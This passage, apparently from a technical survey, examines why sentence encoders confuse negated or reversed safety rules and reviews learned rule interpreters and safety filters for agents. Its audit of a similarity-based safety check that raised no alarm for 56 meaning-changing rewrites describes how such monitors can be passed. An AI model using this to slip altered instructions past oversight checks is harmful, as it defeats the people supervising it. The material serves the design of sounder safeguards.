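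Researchers have measured the problem by comparing a sentence with a paraphrase and with a negated or opposite version. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested six older encoders this way. One of them, sent2vec, had an average cosine of 0.71 for sentence pairs that experts had rated as highly similar, 0.97 for pairs that differed by a negation, and 0.98 for pairs that differed by an antonym. The order was the same for all six encoders, though each group had only 7 to 13 pairs.

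Newer encoders have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined nine general-purpose encoders that perform well on standard benchmarks. One example compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a simple negation. People rated the paraphrase 0.96 for similarity to the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the cosines for five of the encoders.

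| Encoder | Original and paraphrase | Original and negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders placed the negation closer than the true paraphrase, and the ninth produced a tie. A similarity threshold of 0.90 would accept the negation with all nine encoders and reject the paraphrase with six.

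This example is worse than average. Across pairs that people rated between 0.8 and 1, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. For looser pairs, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52%. A hint and a game command will often be a loose pair, because different people write them for different purposes.

Results for spoken-style commands are even worse. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, tested four encoders on requests of the kind people make to digital assistants. An encoder succeeded if it placed a request such as "I want to order a pizza" closer to another with the same purpose, such as "I need pizza", than to "I don't want to order pizza". Success rates were 19% to 24%, and fell to 2% to 4% when the second request only implied its purpose, as "I am really hungry" does. A language model wrote the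 negations, and human checkers judged that about 15% of a sample still conveyed the original purpose. Flawed test items therefore explain some of the failures, but far from all of them.

None of these studies gives a cosine for "turn off the stove" and "turn on the stove". The closest published pair is in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), where two medical trial instructions have a cosine of 0.96 even though one begins "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug". The rest of the sentence is the same in both. The stove instructions also differ only in the word that reverses the action, so their cosine could well be as high. But game commands are much shorter than the sentences in most of these tests, so one changed word makes up more of the text, and an encoder might separate short commands better.

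### Why wording outweighs meaning

People usually reverse an instruction by changing one or two words, but they often restate it by changing nearly all of them. Frias measures this with word overlap, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both. "Turn off the stove" and "turn on the stove" share three of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.60. "Turn off the stove" and "shut down the burner" share only "the", one of seven, an overlap of 0.14. In Frias's test sentences, the average overlap was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. A similarity score that depends heavily on shared words will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the restatement.

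Frias audited a safety check in a working agent system that used such a score. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it raised no alarm for any of them. The rewrites that changed the meaning had cosine similarities from 0.83 to nearly 1.

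The check did worst with weakened obligations, where "must" becomes "should", and with changed quantities; both were harder for it than negation. Both matter for safety hints. For example, "keep the pressure below 5 bar" and "keep the pressure below 50 bar" differ by one digit, but only one of them may be safe.

To separate wording from meaning, Frias built sentence pairs in which reversals and restatements had the same word overlap, and measured the probability that a restatement scores higher than a reversal, where 0.5 is chance. When reversals had high overlap and restatements had low overlap, as in ordinary writing, this probability was zero in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal outscored every restatement. When overlap was equal and high, the two strongest encoder configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90, while the encoder in the audited system stayed near chance. The sets were small,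 with ten pairs for each combination, but they suggest that good encoders register a reversal when differences in wording do not outweigh it.

Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In an easier version of their test, they compared "I need pizza" with "I want to order a pizza" and "I don't want to order pizza" to see which was closer. Neither option is a minimal edit of the original sentence. Success rates rose from below 25% to between 84% and 88%.

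A better threshold does not remove the difficulty, because no fixed threshold suits both pairs with high word overlap and pairs with low overlap. Frias found the best threshold for each kind of pair separately with each encoder, and the two differed by between 0.11 and 0.56, with a median of 0.26. The score alone is not enough to identify which kind a pair is.

### Negation that never reaches the score

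Researchers can use image-text encoders to see where the information about negation goes. These encoders place pictures and sentences in the same space, so a picture of an umbrella should lie close to the words "an umbrella" and far from "no umbrella". Alshehri, Yang and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a widely used image-text encoder, in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026.

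CLIP detected objects well. For a query such as "an umbrella", a picture containing the object scored higher than a picture without it 88% of the time. For "no umbrella", the picture without the object should score higher, but it did so only 11% of the time. The two queries ranked the pictures in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

But the text embeddings do encode negation. When Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "umbrella" from that of "not umbrella", and did the same for many other objects, the differences pointed in broadly similar directions. Ranking pictures by this difference alone favoured those without the object 70% of the time.

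To explain why this signal has so little effect, they split the embedding of the negated query into two parts. One part, $t_{\text{concept}}$, lies along the embedding of the object's name, and the rest, $t_{\text{rest}}$, lies at right angles to it. The similarity with a picture's embedding $v$ is then a sum:

$$v \cdot t = v \cdot t_{\text{concept}} + v \cdot t_{\text{rest}}$$

In an invented example, a picture with an umbrella scores 0.25 on the first part and −0.01 on the second, while a picture without one scores 0.18 and 0.01. The second part correctly favours the picture without the umbrella, but the picture with the umbrella has the higher total, 0.24 against 0.19. Multiplying the second part by 5 changes the totals to 0.20 and 0.23, so the picture without the umbrella now scores higher. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the second part in CLIP, the success rate for single negations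 rose from 12% to about 66%.

Amplification failed for queries such as "neither umbrella nor person". For these queries, the second part itself favoured pictures containing the objects, so strengthening it could not correct the ranking. The encoder therefore has a usable signal for a simple "not", but may not have one for more complicated sentences.

Sound encoders behave similarly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that a negated description was slightly closer to its affirmative version than to a true paraphrase in both of the audio-text encoders it tested. In one of them, two descriptions that differed only in which sound was negated had a similarity of 0.90. The embedding depended much more on which sounds a sentence mentioned than on which of them should be absent. If text encoders treat hints the same way, "turn off the gas, do not turn off the fan" may be nearly indistinguishable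 from the dangerous instruction "turn off the fan, do not turn off the gas."

These findings suggest changing how a system uses the embeddings as well as how it trains the encoder. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further, most of them specifically on negation, ranked the picture without the object higher only 9% to 19% of the time. Alshehri and colleagues got much better results by removing the negation from the query before encoding it, then applying the negation to the score.

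### Why "do not open the valve" can open the valve

Suppose a pressurised tank has a closed valve and a safety hint reads "do not open the valve". The table shows invented similarity scores for that hint and for a positive version.

| Available command | "do not open the valve" | "keep the valve closed" |
|---|---|---|
| open valve | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| close valve | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| read gauge | 0.31 | 0.30 |
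| wait | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With the first hint, a nearest-match system selects "open valve", the one command the hint forbids. The command repeats most of the hint's words, and "not" changes the embedding too little to offset this overlap.

Choosing the closest command is the wrong procedure for a prohibition, even with a perfect encoder. A recommendation such as "turn off the stove" describes something to do, so one command can be its best match, whereas a prohibition only rules something out. Reading the gauge and waiting both comply with "do not open the valve", but neither means the same thing as the prohibition.

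The same high similarity is useful if a match means danger. Lou and colleagues' system treats closeness to a rule as a sign of a violation, so "do not open the valve" should match an agent that is opening the valve. But positive rules then cause trouble, because an agent that obeys "close the valve" also matches the rule, and the system could wrongly record a violation. Designers cannot rely on the encoder to detect from the word "not" whether a match means that the agent is following the rule or breaking it.

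### Stating the safe action

The easiest remedy is to write hints in positive form. "Keep the valve closed" gives "close valve" the highest similarity in the table, so the system selects a safe command. IBM's antonym step makes a similar change automatically when it turns "burning" into "extinguish".

Positive phrasing solves the problem of "not", but the encoder can still confuse opposites. In the table, "open valve" still has a similarity of 0.76 with the positive hint, so a system that accepts everything above 0.75 would recommend both "open valve" and "close valve". Choosing only the closest command avoids this as long as the encoder ranks "close valve" higher. But if "close valve" is missing from the list because the valve is already closed, "open valve" becomes the closest match again.

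Some prohibitions also have no natural positive form. For example, "Do not enter the red room" permits every other room. Rewording it as "Stay in the hall" keeps the agent out of the red room but also forbids the other rooms, so the agent may never finish its task.

### Encoders that respond to negation

Another remedy is to change the embeddings. Cao's method leaves the encoder itself untouched and gives some dimensions of its vectors more weight than others. It uses groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so one can calculate how much each dimension contributes to the similarity of each pair. A useful dimension contributes more to the similarity with the paraphrase than to the similarity with the negation. If $\bar v_k$ is the average difference for dimension $k$, rescaled so that the largest is 1, the weight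 is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a \bar v_j}}$$

and the system multiplies the embedding by these weights before computing the cosine. The constant $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour useful dimensions.

For example, suppose a vector has two dimensions that each contribute 0.48 to its similarity with the paraphrase, for a cosine of 0.96. They contribute 0.72 and 0.26 to its similarity with the negation, for a cosine of 0.98, so the negation is closer. Subtracting the negation's contributions from the paraphrase's gives −0.24 for the first dimension, which gets little weight, and 0.22 for the second, which gets much more. This weighting favours the paraphrase.

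On simple negations, the weights raised the average accuracy of the eight general-purpose encoders from 77% to 82%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. Cao also used a harder test in which sentences combine negations with antonyms, and the encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. A system needs a similar ability to connect "do not leave the valve open" with "close valve". Weights learned from the simple negations raised accuracy on this test by only about two points. Weights learned from 200 examples of the harder kind raised it from 59% to 74%, and a thousand examples brought it to only 75%. The best encoder tested, which has seven billion parameters, went from 82% to 87%. An error rate of about one in eight is much better than one in three or four, but it is still high for a component that decides whether to open a valve.

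Other researchers have trained the encoder itself. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) further trained a common sentence encoder on about 60,000 sentence pairs, most of them involving negations and paraphrases. On a separate benchmark, the sensitivity of its similarity score to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, but its sensitivity to antonyms rose only from 0.07 to 0.24. This training would therefore help less with the stove than with the valve, because "turn on" and "turn off" are opposites that don't contain "not".

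The extra training also made the encoder worse at other tasks. Its score for retrieving relevant documents fell from 43 to 36, and its score for grouping texts by topic fell from 44 to 38. A hint system also needs to recognise topics, because it must first find the hints about stoves. It could use the original encoder to find the relevant hints and the retrained one to check their direction. Cao similarly recommends applying the weights only in tasks where negation matters.

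*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains the same base encoder on hedged sentences as well as negated ones. That could help with weakened obligations such as "should" in place of "must", which the check in Frias's audit handled worst.

Frias's results are a reason not to trust such repairs too early. One attempt combined cosine with word overlap. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and altered rewrites, was 75% on one set of sentences but 53% on a set written separately. Another used a network that processes both sentences together to detect contradictions. This seems better suited to the task, but its accuracy also fell to about chance on the separately written set. That set had only 40 rewrites, so the estimates are imprecise. Even so, a designer who tests a repair only on hints written by its builders could easily overestimate how well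 it works.

### Separating forbidden from recommended actions

The remaining remedy is to remove the word "not" before the comparison. A person or a language model reads "do not open the valve" once and adds "open valve" to a list of forbidden actions. The encoder then only has to find commands that mean "open valve", and the system blocks the ones it finds.

Alshehri and colleagues' repair for images follows this principle. A language model separates a query into the things it mentions and marks the ones that should be absent. The system converts the similarity $s$ between a picture and each thing into an estimate of presence:

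$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - \mu)}}$$

The method uses $p$ for things that should be present and $1-p$ for things that should be absent. With its settings for CLIP, β = 30 and μ = 0.22, a similarity of 0.27 gives $p$ = 0.82, so the score for "no umbrella" is 0.18. Using $1-p$ reverses the ranking, and the success rate for "no X" queries rose from 11% to 89%. The full method, which also handles "and", "or" and "neither", chose the right caption 85.5% of the time on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 58.3% for the original CLIP and 73.2% for the best specially trained version.

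The method still depends on a well-chosen midpoint μ. Lowering it from 0.22 to 0.18 cut accuracy on single negations from 88% to 58%, so changing the encoder would require new settings, as with an ordinary threshold. The method also cannot make up for poor recognition. Its accuracy was 90% for objects that CLIP detects reliably and 76% for those it detects badly.

Tests with robots give mixed support for separate lists. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) tested Octo, a robot-control network, on 800 commands containing a prohibition, such as "do not" or "avoid". In 70% of cases, Octo's movement was close to the one it made for the original command without the prohibition. *STAGE* then added a check in which a language model fills in a form with separate fields for allowed and blocked actions. This check stopped all 800 commands, while a language model that gave only a yes-or-no verdict stopped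 36.5% of them.

But the 800 commands followed fixed patterns, and the advantage disappeared with more varied wording. On 300 other invalid instructions, the form-based check stopped 78% and the direct verdict 87%. The direct verdict also let through more of the ordinary commands, 98% compared with 94%. Together, the two stopped all 300 and let through 92% of ordinary commands. Separate lists make the decision easier to inspect, but someone or something still has to put each action on the right list.

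They also leave the problem of opposites in a text game. Suppose the forbidden action is "open valve", the recommended action is "close valve", and the game uses other verbs for both actions. The similarities are again invented.

| Available command | Similarity to "open valve" (forbidden) | Similarity to "close valve" (recommended) |
|---|---|---|
| unscrew valve | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| shut valve | 0.80 | 0.88 |
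| read gauge | 0.31 | 0.30 |

A system that blocks every command with a similarity of at least 0.75 to the forbidden action correctly blocks "unscrew valve", but it also blocks "shut valve", which might be the only way to make the tank safe. Raising the threshold to 0.82 permits both. A better rule blocks a command only if its similarity to the forbidden action meets the threshold and exceeds its similarity to the recommended action. With a threshold of 0.75, this rule blocks "unscrew valve" but permits "shut valve" and "read gauge".

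The comparison works because shared words such as "valve" raise both similarities, so their effects largely cancel out. It also relies on the order of scores, which Tacheny found far more consistent across encoders than their absolute size. But the margin for "unscrew valve" is only 0.04, and a weak encoder could reverse it. If the game's commands are known in advance, a designer can avoid that risk by identifying the dangerous ones by hand and using similarity only for unanticipated wording.

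## Training a network to read the rule

A ready-made sentence encoder has learned which texts are similar, but not which events break which rules. Designers can instead train a network on examples of agents obeying and breaking written rules. One system built this way predicts which cells of a map a rule makes dangerous, and another compares the rule with everything the agent has done so far. Both can handle rules such as "do not walk on water after walking on grass", where whether a step is a violation depends on what the agent did earlier.

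### HazardWorld and its three kinds of rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, a set of games in which every episode comes with a rule in ordinary English. In the grid version, the agent moves around a 13 × 13 map and sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it. It earns 1 point for collecting a ball, 2 for a box and 3 for a key. The map also contains lava, water and grass, which count against the agent only if the rule concerns them. In the robot version, a simulated robot drives to a goal past puddles, vases, pillars and moving cubes.

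| Kind of rule | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | how often the agent may enter a type of cell | "You can get in lava, but only once." |
| Relational | how close the agent may come | "Always stay 1 step away from lava" |
| Sequential | what the agent may touch after an earlier event | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." |

Online workers wrote the sentences. Each saw a picture of the game and a short specification, such as lava with a limit of five, and wrote what they would tell a friend who was playing. A student then removed answers that were off-topic or too vague, leaving 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. The total cost was about $1,500. The wording varies widely. One worker explained a limit on lava by giving the player special shoes, and another gave grass an "explosion radius".

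The rules behind the sentences vary much less than their wording. With three hazards and limits from zero to five, the grid has only 18 budgetary rules. It has at most nine sequential rules, because each pairs one trigger hazard with one that becomes dangerous. HazardWorld is therefore a good test of whether a network can understand new wording but a weak test for new rules.

### From a sentence to a map of forbidden cells

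Yang and colleagues split their agent into two networks. The constraint interpreter turns the sentence into a map of forbidden cells and a violation budget, and the policy network uses both to choose a move.

The interpreter reads the sentence with an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one input to the next, and compresses it into five numbers. It attaches a copy of these numbers to the description of each visible cell. Another network then estimates, for each cell, the probability that the rule makes it dangerous. The resulting 7 × 7 grid is the constraint mask. Unlike an action mask, it doesn't remove moves from the agent's choices. A separate LSTM reads the same sentence and predicts the budget.

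To train the interpreter, Yang and colleagues let an agent wander at random and used the game's true cost function to work out the correct mask and budget at each step. For the mask, training minimises the average error over all $n^2$ visible cells:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[y_{ij}\log \hat y_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-\hat y_{ij})\Big]$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it isn't, and $\hat y_{ij}$ is the predicted probability. A forbidden cell with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For the budget, training minimises the squared difference between the true and predicted numbers.

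The policy network receives the agent's view, the mask and a second grid, the budget mask. On each dangerous cell, the budget mask shows the number of violations so far minus the budget. If the rule allows five steps on lava, every visible lava cell starts at −5, then reaches −2 after three steps and 1 after six. The policy can learn to cross lava while the number is negative and avoid it afterwards. At test time the agent keeps this count using its own predicted mask, so if the interpreter's mask omits a lava cell, the agent also fails to count the step onto it.

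After training the interpreter, Yang and colleagues freeze it and train the policy with projection-based constrained policy optimization. This algorithm first updates the policy to raise reward, then moves it to a nearby policy that keeps estimated cost within budget. It estimates cost from the predicted mask because the agent no longer has access to the true cost function. Yang and colleagues found that training both networks at once risks fitting the policy to masks that are still wrong.

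In their plots, the policy stays within budget throughout its own training. But the interpreter first needed 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, in which the agent moved at random and nothing stopped it from breaking rules. A real robot would need a simulator or existing recordings for this stage.

### Results on new tasks

Yang and colleagues ran the main grid test on 5,000 new maps, using 197 sentences that the agent had never read. They also changed the key's value from 3 points to −3, so an agent that had learned to collect keys now had to avoid them. The policy could keep learning from the new rewards but received no true costs, and the interpreter stayed fixed. They measured violations beyond the budget, so an agent that used its full budget scored zero.

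The agent was compared with three baselines. Two were copies of a single network that receives the sentence and the view together, without a mask or a budget. One copy was trained with the same safe algorithm as the agent, and the other for reward alone. The third baseline was an agent that moved at random.

In the grid, the two-part agent had the fewest excess violations and the highest reward for all three kinds of rule. The single network with safe training had more violations and in most cases earned little reward. Across the whole benchmark, the two-part agent's largest advantages were 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations. The factor of 11 is probably so high largely because the comparison agent earned so little.

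The robot results were less clear-cut, though the two-part agent still did better in most cases. When a budgetary rule allowed no violations, the agent trained only for reward earned the most reward but broke the rule very often. The robot interpreter's task is also easier, because it only has to identify the type of object the rule concerns and predict the budget. Yang and colleagues give no error bars for either version, so small differences between agents may be noise.

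Separating the two networks lets the system obey several rules at once, because every rule becomes a mask of the same size and the masks can be added together. In the grid world, an agent trained on one rule at a time did better than the other agents when it had to follow several, without retraining.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the policy uses the mask by supplying correct masks and budgets and then removing parts of the design. Removing the mask raised excess violations by 67%, but they remained few because the full agent had almost none. Yang and colleagues did not report how often the interpreter missed a forbidden cell or marked a safe one as forbidden, so its errors show up only in the agent's behaviour.

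### A rule that depends on the past

Suppose the rule is "do not walk on water after walking on grass", and two agents cross the same three cells. One walks over water, then bare floor, then grass, and obeys the rule. The other walks over grass, then floor, then water, and breaks it on the last step. The step onto the water can be the same action in the same cell for both agents. Only the history differs, so the correct cost must include it:

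$$C_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent is on water at } t \text{ and was on grass at some earlier step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the rule is "do not walk on water after walking on grass", a system that compares it with the current command gives "walk onto water" the same similarity whether or not the agent has already walked on grass. The rule is also difficult for a ready-made encoder, because "do not walk on grass after walking on water" contains the same words but forbids the opposite order.

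For sequential rules, Yang and colleagues add another LSTM to the interpreter to track where the agent has been. When the rule forbids entering water after walking on grass, a correct mask marks no water cells until the agent walks on grass, and all the water in view from then on. If the LSTM no longer retains the visit to the grass after a long walk, the marks disappear and the agent can break the rule with no predicted cost.

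Even with a perfect memory, the policy network receives only the mask and the budget, never the sentence. The mask is empty until the agent steps on grass, so the policy's input doesn't show beforehand that grass will put the water off limits. If the ball lies beyond the water and the box lies beyond the grass, the agent should fetch the ball first, but the restriction appears in the mask only when it is too late to choose that order.

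### Comparing a rule with the whole trajectory

In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the policy both the rule and a summary of the past. Their Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator embeds an agent's trajectory, the record of its states and actions so far, and compares this embedding with that of a rule. A high cosine similarity means that the trajectory breaks the rule. This resembles the similarity checks in earlier sections, but the network learns what counts as similar from examples of violations.

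The trajectory encoder is a transformer that reads the steps in order and produces an embedding $H_t$ after each one, which summarises everything up to that step. The text encoder starts from BERT and produces an embedding $L$ of the rule. The system multiplies their cosine by a learned scale:

$$\text{sim}_t(\tau, y) = e^{\alpha}\cos(H_t, L)$$

Here τ is the trajectory, $y$ is the rule and α is a number that the network adjusts during training.

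Dong and colleagues train the two encoders on batches of 194 pairs, in each of which the trajectory breaks the rule on its last step. A softmax converts each trajectory's similarities with all the rules in the batch into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the rules the trajectory breaks and lowers the others. For example, if the trajectory is grass, floor, water, its cosines might be 0.6 with "no water after grass", 0.3 with "no grass after water" and 0.2 with "no lava". When the cosines are multiplied by a scale of 10, the softmax gives the correct rule a probability of about 94%. If the cosines for the two orderings were equal, each would get just under half, and training would reduce the trajectory's similarity to the wrong one. The encoders must therefore learn to distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order.

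A trajectory can break several rules at once. Walking on lava after grass violates both "do not touch lava" and "do not touch lava after grass". The training target therefore gives equal weight to every rule the trajectory breaks. The system also does the comparison in reverse, from each rule to all the trajectories, and averages the two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p^{\tau\to y}, q^{\tau\to y}\big) + \text{KL}\big(p^{y\to\tau}, q^{y\to\tau}\big)\Big]$$

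Here $p$ is the predicted distribution, $q$ is the target computed from the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

This teaches the network which trajectories break a rule, but an agent also needs to know when it breaks one. A second term therefore compares the rule with the embedding after each step of the same trajectory. It converts those similarities into shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, and rewards the network for giving the largest share to the final step $T$, where the violation happens:

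$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WT}} = -\frac1T\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t) + \log p_T\Big]$$

For the trajectory of grass, floor and water, shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 give a loss of 0.23. The loss rises to 0.97 with shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which would place the violation at the step onto the grass.

In a test on pairs of trajectories and rules, the trained system caught 98.2% of violations, with a precision of 80.8%. Its accuracy of 98% is less informative because, judging from the three figures together, only about 8% of the pairs were violations. Dong and colleagues chose the threshold that performed best on their test curve, which may inflate the results slightly.

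### Blaming earlier steps

Dong and colleagues end an episode as soon as the agent breaks its rule, so the true cost is zero at every step except the last. An agent that walks on grass and steps into water 50 moves later gets little information about which moves to change. The system has to decide how much each earlier action contributed to the violation, which is an example of the credit assignment problem.

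The translator therefore gives every step a cost, even when no violation has occurred:

$$\hat c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}_t(\tau,y) \ge \beta \\ \text{a learned value between 0 and 1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold β decides whether the rule is broken. To compute the learned value, the system weights the embedding $H_t$ by its similarity to the rule and passes it, together with the rule's embedding, through a small network. Another small network predicts from the rule alone a total cost $\hat C(y)$ for the steps before the violation. Training makes the two agree:

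$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t - \hat C(y)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The complete training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{WT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$. The blame term updates only the two small networks and leaves the encoders unchanged.

The system predicts both sides of that equation, the total cost and the costs of the individual steps, without labels for either. The loss measures only the disagreement between them, so it would be just as low if the system assigned costs to the wrong steps but their sum still matched the total. It is therefore necessary to check in practice whether the system assigns costs to sensible steps.

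In one of three examples from Dong and colleagues, the rule forbade touching lava more than eight times. The cost was close to zero on bare floor, higher on lava, and highest on the eighth lava step, when one more would break the rule. In another, the rule forbade walking on grass after lava. The agent's first walk over grass raised no flag. The cost was larger on the lava steps that followed, and small costs rose gradually as the agent approached grass again.

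The table shows how both systems would handle the rule "do not walk on water after walking on grass" if they worked as intended. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is 0.6 on the unscaled cosine.

| Route | Step | Water marked by the interpreter | Cosine with the rule | Translator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water first | water | no | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Water first | floor | no | 0.10 | 0.01 |
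| Water first | grass | yes | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Grass first | grass | yes | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Grass first | floor | yes | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Grass first | water | yes | 0.80 | 1 |

The translator assigns a cost to stepping on grass, which the rule permits. This early cost is useful when grass often leads to a violation, but it can discourage a harmless route. With a Lagrange multiplier of 4, a cost of 0.20 subtracts 0.8 points, nearly the value of the ball. An agent that has already fetched everything beyond the water may still avoid grass, though it no longer has a reason to.

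### Violation rates and transfer

Dong and colleagues tested the translator in the HazardWorld grid and in a robot navigation task with fixed hazards and movable vases. They wrote more than 200 rules, including some that require arithmetic. Under one of these, the agent starts with 20 health points and loses 3 for each step on one hazard and 2 for each step on another.

The agents were trained with three safe reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and CPPO-PID, by Stooke and colleagues, is a damped version of it. FOCOPS calculates an improved policy that stays within the safety budget, then fits the network to that policy. Each figure in the table is the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule.

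| Task and algorithm | True cost | Predicted cost, no blame for earlier steps | Predicted cost with blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 56% | 28% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 52% | 28% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35% | 29% | 11% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 23% | 10% |

An agent trained for reward alone broke its rule in 88% of grid episodes and 32% of robot episodes. In all six comparisons, the agent using the full translator broke its rule less often than the agent using the true cost function. Their rewards differed by no more than 0.01 in five comparisons, and the translator's agent earned more in the sixth, so its lower violation rates did not come from doing less of the task.

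A predicted cost can work better than the true one, and most of the advantage seems to come from frequent feedback rather than from a better judgement of what the rule means. In the middle column, where earlier steps get no blame, the translator did better than the true cost in four comparisons and worse in two. Adding blame cut violations in five of the six. In the exception, FOCOPS on the grid, it nearly doubled the reward, from 0.79 to 1.52. A designer who already has a true cost function could probably get some of the same benefit by adding warnings before a violation.

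Violation rates remained high. The best agents in the grid broke their rule in 28% of episodes, even though breaking it ended the episode and lost them any reward they had yet to collect.

Dong and colleagues tested transfer by using the translator trained on the HazardWorld grid in LavaWall, without further training. In LavaWall, a wall of lava with one gap separates the agent from its reward. Agents trained with the translator's predicted costs kept violations about as low as agents trained with the true cost. The result shows that the translator doesn't depend on one kind of map, but it doesn't show how the translator would handle an unfamiliar hazard, because HazardWorld already included lava and rules about it.

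When Dong and colleagues lengthened the trajectories, detection improved at first and then declined slightly. They attribute the decline to the transformer's difficulty in summarising a long sequence. This difficulty matters most for sequential rules, because any number of steps may separate the grass from the water.

### What the labels cost

Yang and colleagues' interpreter needs the most detailed labels. Every training observation must be labeled with the cells the rule forbids, and every sentence with its budget. In HazardWorld, the game computes both labels from a cost function written in advance. People write the sentences, which is slow but produces natural wording.

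The translator is trained on trajectories, the rules they break and the step at which each violation occurs, so individual cells don't need labels. Dong and colleagues collected trajectories from an agent moving at random and used a program to describe the violations in English by filling in templates. This takes little effort, but template sentences are more uniform than what people write. The method also still requires formal rules, because the program must recognise a violation before it can describe one. The trained translator would save work later if it can be used in a new environment that has no cost function.

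*TraCeS* (2025) needs no written rules and learns only from a verdict of "accept" or "reject" on a whole trajectory. It estimates each step's chance of avoiding a violation, then multiplies these estimates to get the chance that the trajectory is acceptable. If three steps have chances of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99, the product is 0.59, and most of the blame falls on the middle step. In simulated control tasks, the blame concentrated near the moment when the true running cost crossed its limit, which is the right place for damage that builds up gradually. For the rule about grass and water, the agent might also benefit from some blame much earlier, when it steps on the grass.

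Chua, Wang and Yao proposed in 2025 that a language agent should learn the rules from demonstrations. Their system takes text examples of good and bad behaviour, infers the constraints that separate them, and uses these constraints in a CMDP. They tested it in a small text-based navigation game whose danger zones changed after training. The agent committed fewer violations after the change, and a small language model fine-tuned with the learned constraints committed none. Results from such a small game are weak evidence of how the method would handle more complex rules. Demonstrations can also fit several rules equally well. If none of the good examples includes a step on water, they are consistent with both "never walk on water" and "do not walk on water after walking on grass".

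### Rules unlike those in training

Neither the HazardWorld tests nor the translator's tests show how a network handles a rule that was absent from training. Yang and colleagues tested unseen sentences that expressed the same rules as in training. Dong and colleagues held back a random 20% of their trajectory-rule pairs for testing, so the same rule could appear in both training and test pairs with different trajectories.

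In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a safety filter for a simulated robot arm and tested it directly on objects that were not in its training data. The filter is a network that checks each movement the main controller proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Its inputs are camera images, the arm's position and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box", all encoded by a large robot-control model that other researchers had already trained. Tabbara and colleagues hoped that this model's general knowledge would help the filter handle the new objects.

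The filter also handles late violations differently from the translator. Let $h(s)$ be the arm's distance from the forbidden object minus the smallest distance allowed, so that a negative value means a collision. The filter learns to estimate

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

which is the closest the arm will come to a collision if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the arm is swinging too fast to stop, and $h$ will go from 0.30 to 0.10 and then to −0.05 whatever it does. The value is already −0.05 at the start of the swing, so the filter can object before the collision. A step that leaves a safe way out keeps a positive value. With a suitable memory added to the state, such a filter would let the agent walk on grass, because it could still keep off the water.

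Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter with objects from training and with new ones. In the carrying and wiping tasks, each scene contained a forbidden object and a permitted one, and the researchers steered the arm towards each in turn. A good filter blocks contact with the forbidden object and allows contact with the permitted one. In the stacking tasks, they measured how often the arm picked up only the block that the sentence named at each stage.

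| Measure | Training objects | New objects or colours |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying: touches forbidden object | 26% | 52% |
| Carrying: touches permitted object | 74% | 60% |
| Wiping: touches forbidden object | 38% | 56% |
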